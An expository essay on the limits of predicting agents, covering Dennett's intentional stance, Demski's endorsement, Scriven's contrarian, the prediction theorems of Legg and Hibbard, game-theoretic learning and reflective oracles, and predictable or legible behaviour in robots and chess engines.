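Dennett made the same concession about people outside chess. The intentional stance can't predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, or the precise words of a politician's speech. But it can support confident forecasts that are a little less specific, such as that the trader won't buy utilities today or that the politician will side with the unions. He saw this as a strength, because a forecaster who ignores the details can predict a long chain of events. If the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid Soviet agent, almost anyone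 could foresee the cabinet meeting, his removal from his duties, the news conference and the letters to the editor.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection involving imaginary Martians so good at physics that they could predict human behaviour particle by particle, without ascribing beliefs or desires to anyone. They could say days in advance what ink marks would record the closing value of the Dow Jones index. If the Martians don't need to treat people as believers, perhaps people are believers only from the perspective of less intelligent observers.

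Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern. They could predict the exact finger movements a broker makes when dialing to order 500 shares of General Motors, but they would not see that countless other finger movements, or another broker's, would have affected the market in the same way. He also imagined a prediction contest in which a Martian and a human overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. She asks her husband, who is bringing his boss home within the hour, to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate everything that happens on the way, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles from the house.

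The limit on the intentional stance does not apply to the Martian, who predicts without asking what it would be rational to do. The Martian could predict a champion's every move without knowing the rules of chess, because simulating a player's physics is a way of copying the player. But the simulation requires far more information and computation than any human forecaster has.

### When the agent falls short, and when the predictor does

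The standard objection to Dennett is that real people are not ideally rational. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (first published in 1981), Stich (2011) points out that an ideally rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs. People forget things, miscalculate and overlook consequences. Dennett had written that when a prediction fails, we look first for something the person didn't know or an unusual goal, and only then question the person's rationality. Stich's counterexample is a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little change. Stich supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he values quarters at 23 cents or wants to cheat Stich.

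Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. The "hard line" keeps the ideal of perfect rationality and treats people as approximating it. When someone departs too far from it, the predictor gives up the intentional stance and looks for regularities in the person's behavior, as one would from the design stance. The "soft line" includes particular weaknesses, such as a poor memory, in the description of the agent. Dennett was wary of this and compared it to adding a rule to chess that permits up to a fixed number of illegal moves per game. But he accepted that people do predict lapses, for example that an opponent will forget about a knight once the queen has moved. He later insisted only that such knowledge supplements a framework based on rationality, and he used both lines in a 1987 response to Stich.

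Stich himself thinks we compare other people with ourselves, not with an ideal, which explains why familiar mistakes are easy to understand and very strange ones are baffling. Results from chess support him, or at least the soft line, on the importance of mistakes. The Maia networks, which learned people's errors along with their good moves, predicted amateurs' moves better than much stronger engines did.

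These repairs all deal with an agent that reasons less well than the theory assumes, so they don't help when the predictor is the weaker reasoner. A list of White's bad habits would not help the novice predict the queen's move to g8, because that move is not a mistake.

Dennett says to begin by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as circumstances require, but these revisions can make predictions worse. A novice who sees White's queen land next to Black's king, and doesn't understand why, has an apparent reason to revise downward and conclude that White has blundered, when in fact the novice has missed something. To tell which of them is wrong, the novice needs evidence that doesn't depend on judging the move, such as White's rating.

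A variation on one of Stich's examples illustrates the same point. Oscar is an engineer who must halt any factory operation that could cause an explosion. His data logically imply an equation that every competent safety engineer would recognise as a warning, but nobody knows that they do until a mathematician proves a new theorem six months after an explosion. Stich uses the case to show that we don't blame people for falling short of ideal rationality. An ideal reasoner in Oscar's job would have halted the operation, but its colleagues couldn't have predicted this by asking what the data required, because they didn't have the theorem.

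In both Stich's theory and Dennett's, the novice's predictions are limited by the novice's own chess reasoning. Stich's novice asks what a player like the novice would do, while Dennett's asks what an ideal player would do but can only use a novice's reasoning to answer.

### Adopting a choice without foreseeing it

In 2023 Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, sketched a formal version of the intentional stance that does not require the predictor to work out the agent's choice. His central idea is endorsement. Roughly, Alice endorses Bob's reasoning if she would adopt his conclusions once she learned them.

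The simplest case concerns beliefs. Let P₁ be Alice's probabilities and P₂ be Bob's, and let X be some event. Alice endorses Bob's belief about X if

P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p

In words, if Alice learned that Bob gives X a probability of p, she would give it a probability of p too. The quotation marks indicate that Bob's opinion is a fact about the world that Alice could learn, like a thermometer reading. Demski's example is a coin that Bob has seen and Alice hasn't. Alice gives heads a probability of 0.5, but if she learned that Bob gives it 0.99, she would too. She only has to think that Bob is better informed than she is, not that he is infallible.

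For actions, let A be the set of available actions and let U be Bob's goal. Write C₁ for the action Alice would choose from A in pursuit of U, given her beliefs, and C₂ for the action Bob chooses. Alice endorses Bob as pursuing U if, for every action a that Bob might choose,

C₁(A | "C₂(A) = a") = a

On Demski's account, seeing Bob as an agent means endorsing his choices. Alice endorses Bob's choice if she would choose the same were she trying to achieve his goal and knew what he had chosen. She need not share the goal. Someone playing against Kasparov can endorse his moves as ways of winning while hoping that he loses.

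The definition is a set of if-then statements, one for each action, and includes no forecast of what Bob will do. Before White moves in the chess position above, a novice could give each of the 35 legal moves the same probability and still endorse White's choice. The novice would only have to be willing to play any of those moves in White's place on learning that White had chosen it, even if it gave away the queen.

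Endorsement also explains how someone can be confident in the result without being able to predict the moves. Suppose that a prize is behind one of three doors, and that Bob has seen which one. Alice gives each door a one-in-three chance, so she can only guess which one Bob will pick. But whichever door he picks, she would then pick it too. If Alice always chooses the action with the highest expected value, the general argument takes three steps.

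1. For each action a, if Bob chose a, Alice would expect a to do at least as well as any other action b.
2. Alice can average these comparisons, weighting each by her probability that Bob will choose a.
3. The result is that she expects Bob's choice, whatever it turns out to be, to do at least as well as any b she could name now.

In the example, a door Alice names has a one-in-three chance of hiding the prize, while Bob's door is certain to hide it.

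Bob's advantage with the doors is information, but a stronger chess player sees the same board as everyone else and only reasons better. To cover such cases, Demski dropped an earlier assumption that Alice always finds the action with the highest expected value, because it implied that she had unlimited computing power. Alice can endorse an imperfect player only if her own reasoning is limited too. With unlimited computing power, she would know the best move in every chess position and would refuse to copy Deep Blue whenever it made a mistake, so she would not endorse it.

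Endorsement is therefore most useful where Dennett's recipe is least reliable for predicting exact moves. The recipe works fairly well for a player no stronger than the predictor, apart from ties and mistakes. Endorsement suits a stronger player, whose moves the predictor would copy but can't find. It achieves less than an exact forecast, because trusting a player's moves doesn't tell Alice what they are.

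### Children and a hidden coin

One commenter on Demski's online proposal objected that children are clearly agents, even though the commenter was more competent than they were at everything. An adult who knows a better way to do something won't copy a child's way, so the child does not seem to be an agent by this definition. Another commenter asked about the same consequence in chess, where a strong player would not endorse a weaker player's moves.

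Demski answered that children surprise him often enough in pursuing their own goals that many would meet the definition as it stands. For the rest, he suggested judging them from the perspective of an observer with less time, memory or data. A parent who has a minute to think may reject a child's move in a board game, but might do well to copy it with only a second to think. Another proposal, in a further comment, was to look at actions in finer detail, since an adult who had to pick up a toy by choosing the force in each of the child's muscles would probably do worse than the child.

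Judging agency from the perspective of a less capable observer does let children count as agents again, but it may let too many other things count as well. An observer who knew little enough would do well to copy a thermostat's decisions about the boiler. Dennett would not have minded, since he was willing to treat a thermostat as a very simple intentional system. Anyone who wants "agent" to mean more than that has to say how limited the observer's abilities may be.

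The other objection concerned Demski's proposal for ranking the people Alice endorses. Suppose she endorses both Bob and Carol. If she would still follow Carol after learning Bob's choice, but would not follow Bob after learning Carol's, she trusts Carol more. Demski expected this ranking to be transitive, meaning that if Alice ranks Carol above Bob and Bob above Dave, she also ranks Carol above Dave, but he said he had not checked.

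A commenter found a counterexample. Alice has to match a hidden fair coin by choosing 0 or 1, and there are three advisers.

- Y looks at the coin and gives the right answer three times in four.
- Z looks at the coin and gives the right answer 99 times in 100. Its errors are unrelated to Y's.
- X chooses 1 if Z has made an error and 0 otherwise.

If Alice hears from X and Y, she follows Y, because X's answer contains no information about the coin. If she hears from Y and Z, she follows Z, which is right about 97 percent of the time even when the two disagree. So Z ranks above Y, and Y ranks above X. But if she hears from X and Z, and X chooses 1, she knows that Z is wrong and does the opposite of what Z chose.

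Demski accepted the counterexample and wondered whether some other measure of relative endorsement would be transitive. The commenter suggested requiring that the advisers have no information about one another, but was not sure this would work and thought full independence might be too strong a condition.

That restriction would exclude some of the most useful advisers. X has no information about the coin but is still worth consulting, because it can detect when the better adviser has failed. Similarly, an amateur who has read about KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones should copy almost all of its moves, but not when it leaves a surrounded ring undefended.

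## Agents that react to their predictor

A novice's prediction of a master's next move normally doesn't affect the move, because the master doesn't know or care what the novice expects. But an agent that learns of a forecast and doesn't want to fulfil it can choose something else. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), by the philosopher Michael Scriven, uses such an agent to argue against predictability.

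Scriven's chooser cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option it gets. If the predictor announces a forecast, the chooser picks a different option. Even if the predictor keeps the forecast secret, a chooser with the same information and enough computing power can work it out and pick something else.

Scriven thought the silent version, in which the prediction is kept secret, was more damaging. A pollster whose forecasts become wrong because they are published can stop publishing them and still predict correctly in private. But if the chooser can work out any conclusion the information supports and act against it, the predictor cannot reach a correct one, even in secret.

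### A program that does the opposite

The chooser doesn't have to be human, and Scriven noted that it would be simple to program a computer to behave this way. Suppose that a predictor is a program that reads the text of another program and answers "left" or "right", according to which the other program will choose. For any such predictor, someone can write this contrarian:

```
contrarian:
    forecast = predictor(text of contrarian)
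    if forecast is "left", choose right
    if forecast is "right", choose left
```

The program has to contain its own text. It can do this without circularity by storing a template of itself with a gap in it and filling the gap with a copy of the template.

No predictor can be right about the contrarian built from it:

1. Suppose that the predictor reads the contrarian's text and answers "left".
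2. The contrarian's first line makes the same calculation, so it also gets "left". The contrarian then chooses right, and the forecast is wrong.
3. If the predictor answers "right", the contrarian chooses left, and the forecast is wrong again.
4. So the predictor either gives a wrong answer or never gives one.

This is a proof by diagonalization, and the contrarian closely resembles the program D in the proof of the time hierarchy theorem. The proof assumes that the predictor always gives the same answer to the same text. If the predictor randomises, the contrarian can run it many times and choose the option it predicts less often, so the predictor will be correct at most about half the time.

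The predictor in this proof can be arbitrarily intelligent. The contrarian is only three lines long, plus a copy of the predictor, and it uses the predictor's competence much as the Go attacker used KataGo's. If the predictor announces its forecast, the contrarian doesn't need the copy. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, point out that a device that outputs 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1, would be enough. Such a device is no good at anything else, so its success against a brilliant predictor doesn't come from competence, and Vinge's Principle doesn't explain it.

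Announcing the opposite of its forecast doesn't help the predictor, because the contrarian reacts to the final answer, however many times the predictor has reversed it. An onlooker who hears the predictor say "left" can safely bet on right, provided the contrarian isn't trying to thwart the onlooker too. Scriven observed that a chooser with n options can defeat at most n − 1 predictors at once. For example, if the only options are left and right, and two predictors give different answers, one of them must be correct.

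Scriven proposed an experiment to counter the intuition that a predictor who knew everything about him would name the option he was bound to take. Someone announces a random guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he does the opposite. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is only 1 in 1,024, so he has almost certainly defied at least one forecast that such a predictor would have made.

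### Who has time to finish

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson pointed out a gap in Scriven's argument when the chooser has to calculate the forecast for itself. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will calculate in order to forecast the choice, and the chooser has to work out what the predictor will calculate in order to defy the forecast. Scriven assumed that both could have enough time at once, although the time each needs depends on how much the other calculates. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to accept this assumption, and thought the odd conclusion it led to was a good reason to reject it.

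Suppose a predictor must answer within a million steps. A contrarian with slightly more than a million steps can run the predictor to the end and reverse its answer, or go left if no answer arrives. The predictor can't predict this contrarian correctly. But a second predictor, with two million steps, can run the contrarian to the end and report what it chooses. A new contrarian with slightly more than two million steps could then reverse the second predictor's answer, and so on.

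So no predictor can predict every contrarian, but each contrarian that eventually chooses can be predicted by some predictor. Scriven wanted a stronger result, a single chooser whose choices no possible predictor could foresee. Lewis and Richardson argued that he had shown only that some predictors lack the computing power to predict some choosers.

Lewis and Richardson also considered a chooser that can delay its decision for as long as its calculations take. It would outlast any predictor with a fixed time limit. But if the chooser can have unlimited time, so can the predictor, and then neither ever stops. Lewis and Richardson did not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle, and if the chooser never decides, there is no decision to predict anyway.

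Rummens and Cuypers reply that the race disappears if the predictor has to write down its forecast at a set time and the chooser then reads it. Even an infinitely fast predictor can lose, because the chooser only has to read one digit and write the other. This is correct, but it makes the forecast public, and Lewis and Richardson objected to the case where the chooser has to compute a private forecast. In that case, more computing time can decide who prevails. If the forecast is private and the chooser can't compute it, a contrarian is no harder to predict than anyone else.

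A predictor that must make its forecast public may still know what will happen. Rummens and Cuypers imagine a predictor that prints 0 whenever it can't find a forecast that would come true. Anyone who knows this rule, including the predictor, can tell that the contrarian will choose 1. But the predictor can't print 1, because the contrarian would then choose 0. It could put the right answer in a sealed envelope, as long as the contrarian reacted only to the printed one.

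A private forecast is hard to use without revealing it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent looks at a driver's record and refuses to cover him for collisions. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, and drives more carefully. Using secret knowledge of an opponent even once may alert them, so Scriven advised predictors to save it for when the stakes are high.

### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

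A forecast can change people's behaviour and still come true. Scriven discusses a result of the economist Herbert Simon, who showed that a pollster can in some circumstances correctly announce the exact percentage of a group that will act in a certain way, even though the group reacts to the announcement.

Suppose that a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a poll, but that two percent of all voters switch to the underdog for every ten points by which a published forecast exceeds 50 percent. A forecast of 60 percent would be wrong because it would lower the vote to 58 percent, whereas a forecast of 58.3 percent would be correct. To find that number, the pollster has to know how voters will react to the forecast.

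Scriven pointed out that there may be no self-consistent forecast if the reaction is sudden. Suppose a candidate has 52 percent support, and four percent of the voters desert as soon as a forecast predicts a win. If the pollster forecasts a win, the candidate gets 48 percent and loses. If the pollster forecasts a defeat, the candidate gets 52 percent and wins. The contrarian program also switches from one option to the other with nothing in between, so no announcement can be self-consistent.

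### How complex a predictor has to be

Shane Legg used the same reversal to prove a general limit on predictors in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). His predictors are programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however many it has made by then. Legg gives predictors unlimited time and memory. He defines the complexity of a sequence or a predictor as the length of the shortest program for it.

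He gives a short proof that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

1. Take any predictor p. Let the first symbol of a sequence be the opposite of p's first guess, the second symbol the opposite of p's guess after seeing the first, and so on. The predictor gets every symbol wrong.
2. A program can produce this sequence by running p and reversing its answers. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than p, by some constant c for the extra lines.
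3. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have a complexity greater than n.
4. So the complexity of p is greater than n − c.

For example, two simple prediction rules can each fail on a sequence that is just as simple. Suppose one predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. The sequence built to make every guess wrong is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A predictor that expects the symbols to alternate would learn this sequence easily, but it would get every symbol of 1, 1, 1, 1 wrong, which the first predictor would learn.

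Legg also proved that a predictor only slightly more complex than n is enough to learn them all, so the limit is nearly exact.

The theorem resembles Vinge's Principle, with "complex" in place of "intelligent", but it is about learning all sequences up to some complexity, while Vinge's Principle is about one particular stronger agent. A very simple predictor may be able to learn a single sequence far more complex than itself. For example, the shortest program for a million random digits followed by endless 0s has to contain the random digits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 is right about every symbol after the first million. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a simple predictor could learn to foresee a particular stronger agent's moves.

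Legg showed that some individual sequences require a complex predictor, but these sequences are almost impossibly slow to compute. If a program can produce the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps from some point on, then one fixed and fairly simple predictor can learn the sequence. It runs every program of length n or less for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, keeps those whose output matches the symbols so far, and guesses whatever the first of them produces next. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, notes in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* that for n above 400, the 2ⁿ limit exceeds one physicist's estimate of the number of operations the universe has ever performed. So a short program could, in principle, learn any sequence that a physical agent can produce, although no physical computer could run it.

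Complexity in Legg's sense is also a poor measure of competence. A chess program that searches every continuation to the end of the game would fit on a few pages and, given enough time, would play perfectly. A program that looks up its moves in an enormous table of random numbers would be far more complex and would play terribly. Competence also depends on how long an agent takes to get its results, which the theorem doesn't account for.

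Legg extended the theorem to measures of complexity that count computing time, which works because reversing an answer takes almost no computing time. Hibbard turned prediction into a game. In each round, a predictor names 0 or 1 and an evader chooses 0 or 1, and each can see everything the other did in earlier rounds. The predictor wins the round if the two match. Hibbard proved that for any computable limit on running time, there is a predictor that, from some point on, wins every round against any evader that stays within the limit, and there is an evader that does the same against any predictor that stays within it.

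Like Legg's simple predictor, the winning predictor tries all possible opponents and keeps those that fit the record. The winning evader runs the same kind of program and reverses the result. In either role, the winner needs vastly more computing time than its opponent because it has to search for the opponent's program. A contrarian that already has a copy of the predictor needs only a few extra steps.

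Hibbard also ran the game with small programs that record an opponent's habits in a table. The winner of each round got a bigger table and the loser a smaller one. Under a wide range of settings, one side ended up with all the memory and kept it. This is weak evidence about ordinary competition, because the memory rule favours whoever is ahead. Adding more random choices made the contest stable.

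### Matching pennies

Hibbard's game is a repeated version of matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. Player A wins a dollar if the sides match, and player B wins a dollar if they differ.

Let q be the probability that B shows heads. If A shows heads, A wins a dollar with probability q and loses one with probability 1 − q, for an average gain of 2q − 1. If A shows tails, the average gain is 1 − 2q. When q is 0.7, A can make an average of 40 cents a round by showing heads every time. A can exploit B unless q is one half, and B can likewise exploit A unless A shows heads half the time. So the game has a single Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Each player picks heads or tails at random with equal probability, and both break even on average.

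A predictor with a perfect copy of B's program knows B's policy exactly, but without B's random seed it can predict only half of B's moves on average. Like B, the copy shows heads half the time, independently of B, so the two match with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Any other guess that doesn't depend on B's seed, such as always guessing heads, would do just as well.

If B showed heads 70 percent of the time, a predictor that guessed by drawing a move from the copy would match B in 58 percent of rounds (0.7² + 0.3²). It would do better to use the copy only to learn the odds and then always guess heads, which would be right 70 percent of the time.

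A novice with a fair coin breaks even at this game against any opponent, including a superintelligence. The coin has to be truly random, because Hibbard's theorem implies that an opponent with enough extra computing time can learn to predict a program that imitates randomness.

Having more options also helps an agent that wants to stay unpredictable. In Scriven's Cold War example, a country can defend only one of two cities, with a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack there. If the attacker picks a city at random, the defence succeeds 37.5 percent of the time. If the attacker picks from five cities instead, the figure falls to 15 percent. In other games an agent gains by letting its opponent foresee its move, because it can then make a commitment that the opponent has to take into account.

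### Players who try to learn each other's odds

In the equilibrium of matching pennies, neither player can predict the other's moves, but both can predict the odds of each move. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that perfectly rational players may be unable to learn even the odds. Their players compete for prizes such as an ice cream or a bag of chips, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

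The theorem covers two-player games in which one side's gain is roughly the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomize among all their options.

- Each player's payoffs differ from the standard ones by small random amounts. Chance fixes these once, before play begins, and only the player concerned knows them.
- The players repeat the game for ever. Each always does what is best given their forecasts, and may care about future rounds as well as the present one.
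- The players base their forecasts only on the moves they have seen.

If the private differences are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning method the players use. That is, the average squared error in that player's forecasts of the odds does not shrink to zero.

For example, suppose that both players care only about the present round, and that B has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds, ending on heads. A expects tails, so A plans to show tails. But if B is a good predictor, B foresees this and shows heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. If both players are sure what to show, one of them must be badly mistaken about the other, so both can forecast well only if at least one chooses at random.

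A strictly rational player chooses at random only when the two options are worth exactly the same. Suppose B, given the moves so far, thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127. B is then indifferent only if B's payoffs for the four outcomes satisfy one exact equation. B could have reached only finitely many forecasts by that round, and the chance that randomly drawn payoffs satisfy any of the corresponding equations is zero. So B practically never randomises, and neither does A. Foster and Young needed a longer argument for players who look ahead, because they can interact in more complicated ways.

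The proof depends on strict rationality. Its step about exact indifference would not apply to a player who tossed a coin whenever two options were nearly equal in value. An outside observer may find the game more orderly than the players do. If each player expects the other to follow the average of past moves, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium. Yet each player keeps making confident choices while predicting that the other will move at random.

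In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997), John Nachbar had earlier found a similar conflict between predicting well and playing well, without uncertainty about payoffs. His players update their beliefs by the rules of probability and choose the best strategy given those beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved in 1993 that such players learn to predict each other if each initially gives some probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy. Nachbar asked whether players could be expected to start with such beliefs.

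He supposed that each player is open to a set of "conventional" strategies and can learn to predict any of them. The set could contain all strategies below some level of complexity. He required the set to be neutral, meaning roughly that it doesn't depend on the payoffs, it treats the two players alike, and if it includes a strategy, it also includes the same strategy with the names of the moves swapped. He also required it to include some strategies that don't randomise. The argument for matching pennies then goes as follows.

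1. Let s be a conventional strategy for A that never randomises.
2. Let s′ be the strategy for B that works out what s will show in each round and shows the other side. It wins every round. Since s′ is just s with heads and tails swapped, it is also conventional.
3. A can learn to predict s′. Once A has done so, A would do better to match it than to go on playing s.
4. So s can't be the best strategy for a player who is open to s′. The same goes for strategies that randomise, because a random mixture can be best only if every strategy in the mixture is.

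The strategy s′ is Scriven's contrarian again. If both players can learn to predict all the conventional strategies, neither has a best strategy that is conventional, so each picks a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. Nachbar proved this for matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and several other games, however patient the players are, and for a much larger class of games if the players care little enough about the future.

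The 1996 working paper includes an example with three conventional strategies: always heads, always tails, and tossing a coin. A player who thinks all three are possible should watch the first round and then exploit what it suggests, but none of the three strategies does that. Suppose that both players show heads in the first round. A then keeps showing heads, expecting B to repeat heads, while B switches to tails, expecting A to repeat heads, and B wins every later round. Once B shows tails, A rules out "always heads" and "always tails" and concludes that B is tossing a coin. Heads is as good as tails against a coin, so A can keep showing heads and losing forever without being irrational by A's own standards.

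Enlarging the set of conventional strategies doesn't solve the problem as long as the set stays neutral, because the best reply gets more complicated as the set grows. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the result to a more general class of beliefs and games. As with Legg's theorem, predicting a whole class of strategies requires a predictor more complicated than the class, and two players can't each be more complicated than the other.

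### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

The same difficulty arises when two programs that can read each other's code play matching pennies. If each runs the other to find out its move, neither ever finishes. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) restored consistency by giving up forecasts of single moves and letting some answers be random.

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. A reflective oracle takes a number p and a program M that outputs 0 or 1, and answers whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may consult the oracle too. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

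Now let a contrarian ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, and do the opposite.

- If the probability were greater than one half, the oracle would answer yes, and the contrarian would always output 0. That is a contradiction.
- If the probability were less than one half, the oracle would answer no, and the contrarian would always output 1. That is a contradiction too.
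- If the probability is exactly one half, the oracle may answer yes half the time and no half the time. The contrarian then outputs 0 half the time and 1 half the time, as it should.

The random answer provides the halfway point that the election with the sudden reaction lacked. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle satisfies these rules for all such programs at once.

Scriven thought a contrarian could defeat forecasts of probabilities as easily as forecasts of single choices. If the predictor gives an option a probability of r percent, the chooser can take it 100 − r percent of the time. This fails when r is 50, because the chooser then takes the option exactly as often as forecast. Nachbar describes a contrarian without this weakness, which always takes an option if the forecast gives it a probability of one half or less, and never takes it otherwise. If this contrarian can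 read the forecast exactly, the forecast is always wrong by at least one half. The reflective oracle avoids this because it reports only whether the probability is above or below a threshold, and answers randomly when the probability equals the threshold.

When several agents use such an oracle to choose their best actions, they always play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, each shows heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues also proved the converse, that for any Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. In a game with several equilibria, the oracle therefore determines which one the agents play, so unlike Foster and Young's players, they don't have to learn it from each other's moves.

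No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle's answers, but a limiting process can. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes strategies that a program can compute in the limit, meaning that its successive answers eventually settle on the right one, although nobody can tell when they have. This class is large enough to satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's requirement in any computable game, because each player's beliefs can include the strategies the others actually use. Some of these strategies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium even if the players don't know what game they are playing. In matching pennies, the players still couldn't predict each other's next move correctly more than about half the time.

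## Agents that choose to be predictable

Scriven's chooser picks whatever option makes a forecast wrong. An agent can also do the opposite and pass over a better move to make an observer's forecast come true. Designers sometimes want this, because a person who works beside a robot or has to take over from a program may benefit more from a good move they expected than from a slightly better one that surprises them.

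### The price of predictability

Let V be the value of an agent's best policy. Choose an observer and an error rate e, and let V(e) be the value of the best policy whose moves that observer gets wrong at most a fraction e of the time. The price of predictability is then

price(e) = V − V(e)

If e is 1, every policy qualifies, so the agent loses no performance. Lowering e leaves fewer policies to choose from, so the loss in performance can only stay the same or grow.

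When e is zero, the argument for Vinge's Principle sets a minimum on how much value the agent gives up to be predictable. If an observer with the same goal and options foresees every move, unaided and in time, the agent's policy is worth no more than W, the value of the best policy the observer could carry out alone. The agent therefore gives up at least V − W, its whole advantage over the observer.

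The minimum drops quickly if the observer accepts a few surprises. By the bound for imitators, it is V − W − T × e in a game of T moves with one point at stake. One surprise per game is enough to reduce it to zero, even if the agent always wins and the observer always loses. An agent that surprises the observer that often might therefore lose no strength, although the argument doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists.

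Suppose an agent can choose between three moves. Move A is worth 10 points, B is worth 7 and C is worth 4. An observer doesn't see why A is good, so they expect B.

- An agent that ignores the observer plays A and gets 10.
- An agent that must be foreseeable plays B and gets 7, so the price is 3. The observer would also have played B, so the agent has given up exactly its advantage.
- If the observer accepts one wrong forecast in five, the agent can play A a fifth of the time. It then averages 7.6, and the price is 2.4.
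- For a weaker observer who expects C, the price of complete predictability is 6.

If the observer sees move A succeed and learns to expect it, the agent no longer gives up any performance by being predictable, but only because the observer can now play A too.

An agent that can surprise its observer only a few times should do so on the moves that matter most. Suppose the surprising move is worth 0.1 points more than the expected one in each of nine rounds, and 3 points more in the tenth. An agent that never surprises the observer gives up 3.9 points, while one that does so only in the tenth round gives up 0.9. Fu and colleagues' experiment with two language models suggests that real tasks may often be like this.

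### Robots whose movements people can read

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable movement from legible movement. A robot's movement is predictable if an observer who knows the goal would have expected that path. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it from the path. Both definitions assume that the observer expects the robot to move efficiently, so the observer considers a goal less likely if the path so far would be a wasteful way to reach it.

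Suppose two bottles stand 20 centimetres apart, a metre in front of a robot's hand, and the robot is reaching for the one on the right. If the hand goes straight there, the first 20 centimetres tell an observer little, because starting that way would make a trip to the left bottle only half a centimetre longer. If the hand instead sets off at 45 degrees to the right, the same distance adds 8.7 centimetres to a trip to the left bottle and 5.5 to a trip to the right one. That difference of over three centimetres is a much better clue to the goal. But the robot has to travel 5.5 centimetres further, and an observer who already knew the goal would have expected the straight path.

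Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) then searched for the most legible path while limiting how surprising the movement could be. In tests with novice users, legibility rose significantly as long as the robot stayed within the limit. Beyond it, the movement confused people and made them less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

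Legible motion helps an observer predict the outcome early, whereas predictable motion lets them predict the exact movement. The straight reach is predictable because anyone can see that it is the shortest path. As in noughts and crosses, an agent loses nothing by being predictable when the observer can also find the best move.

### Chess engines with a weak partner

In chess, the best move is often one that a weak player can't follow up. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built engines to partner with the weakest Maia network, which imitates players rated around 1100. They compared these engines with a small version of Leela that plays at about 3050. The partners played in two formats and couldn't consult each other.

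- **Tag team.** Before each move, a coin toss decides which partner plays it.
- **Hand and brain.** The strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chooses a move with it.

The Tree engine searches ahead using only Maia's network, so it looks for continuations that Maia would play. Expector has models of the other players. In tag team, it simulates the next two turns for every result of the coin tosses and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. Attuned is Leela trained further on 10,000 team games. In the table, the opposing team is always Leela paired with another copy of Maia, and a draw counts as half a win.

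| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

(The scores alone are for the tag-team versions. Attuned's hand-and-brain version scored 4.5 percent.)

All three engines beat Leela's team, although Leela easily beats each of them in ordinary chess. A score of 14 percent corresponds to a deficit of about 315 Elo points, and 12.5 percent to about 340.

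These deficits overstate how much strength the engines gave up to suit their partner. Tree never had Leela's strength, and Expector considers only five moves and searches less deeply than Leela. A variant of Attuned gives a better idea of the trade-off between strength and teamwork. Hamade and colleagues trained it only on Leela's moves from the team games, not Maia's, and used more games. Playing alone against Leela, it scored 36.5 percent, a deficit of only about 95 points, but its tag-team score was 52 percent, compared with 55 percent for the original Attuned.

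In the tag-team games, Expector played slightly worse moves than Leela, but Maia played much better moves with Expector as its partner than with Leela. Expector's moves reduced the chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Maia's moves reduced it by 3.37 points when its partner was Expector and 4.21 when its partner was Leela.

The engines that did well in hand and brain were also easier for Maia to predict. Maia would have chosen Leela's move in 44 percent of positions, Attuned's in 52 percent and Tree's in 60 percent. But more agreement is not always better. A partner that always agrees with Maia can't correct its mistakes, and when Maia chose every move alone, which amounts to having such a partner, the team scored only 40 percent.

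The engines succeed partly because they are easy to follow and partly because they set traps for the opposing Maia. In tag team, a version of Expector that only set traps scored 62.5 percent, while one that only tried to help its partner scored 57.0 percent.

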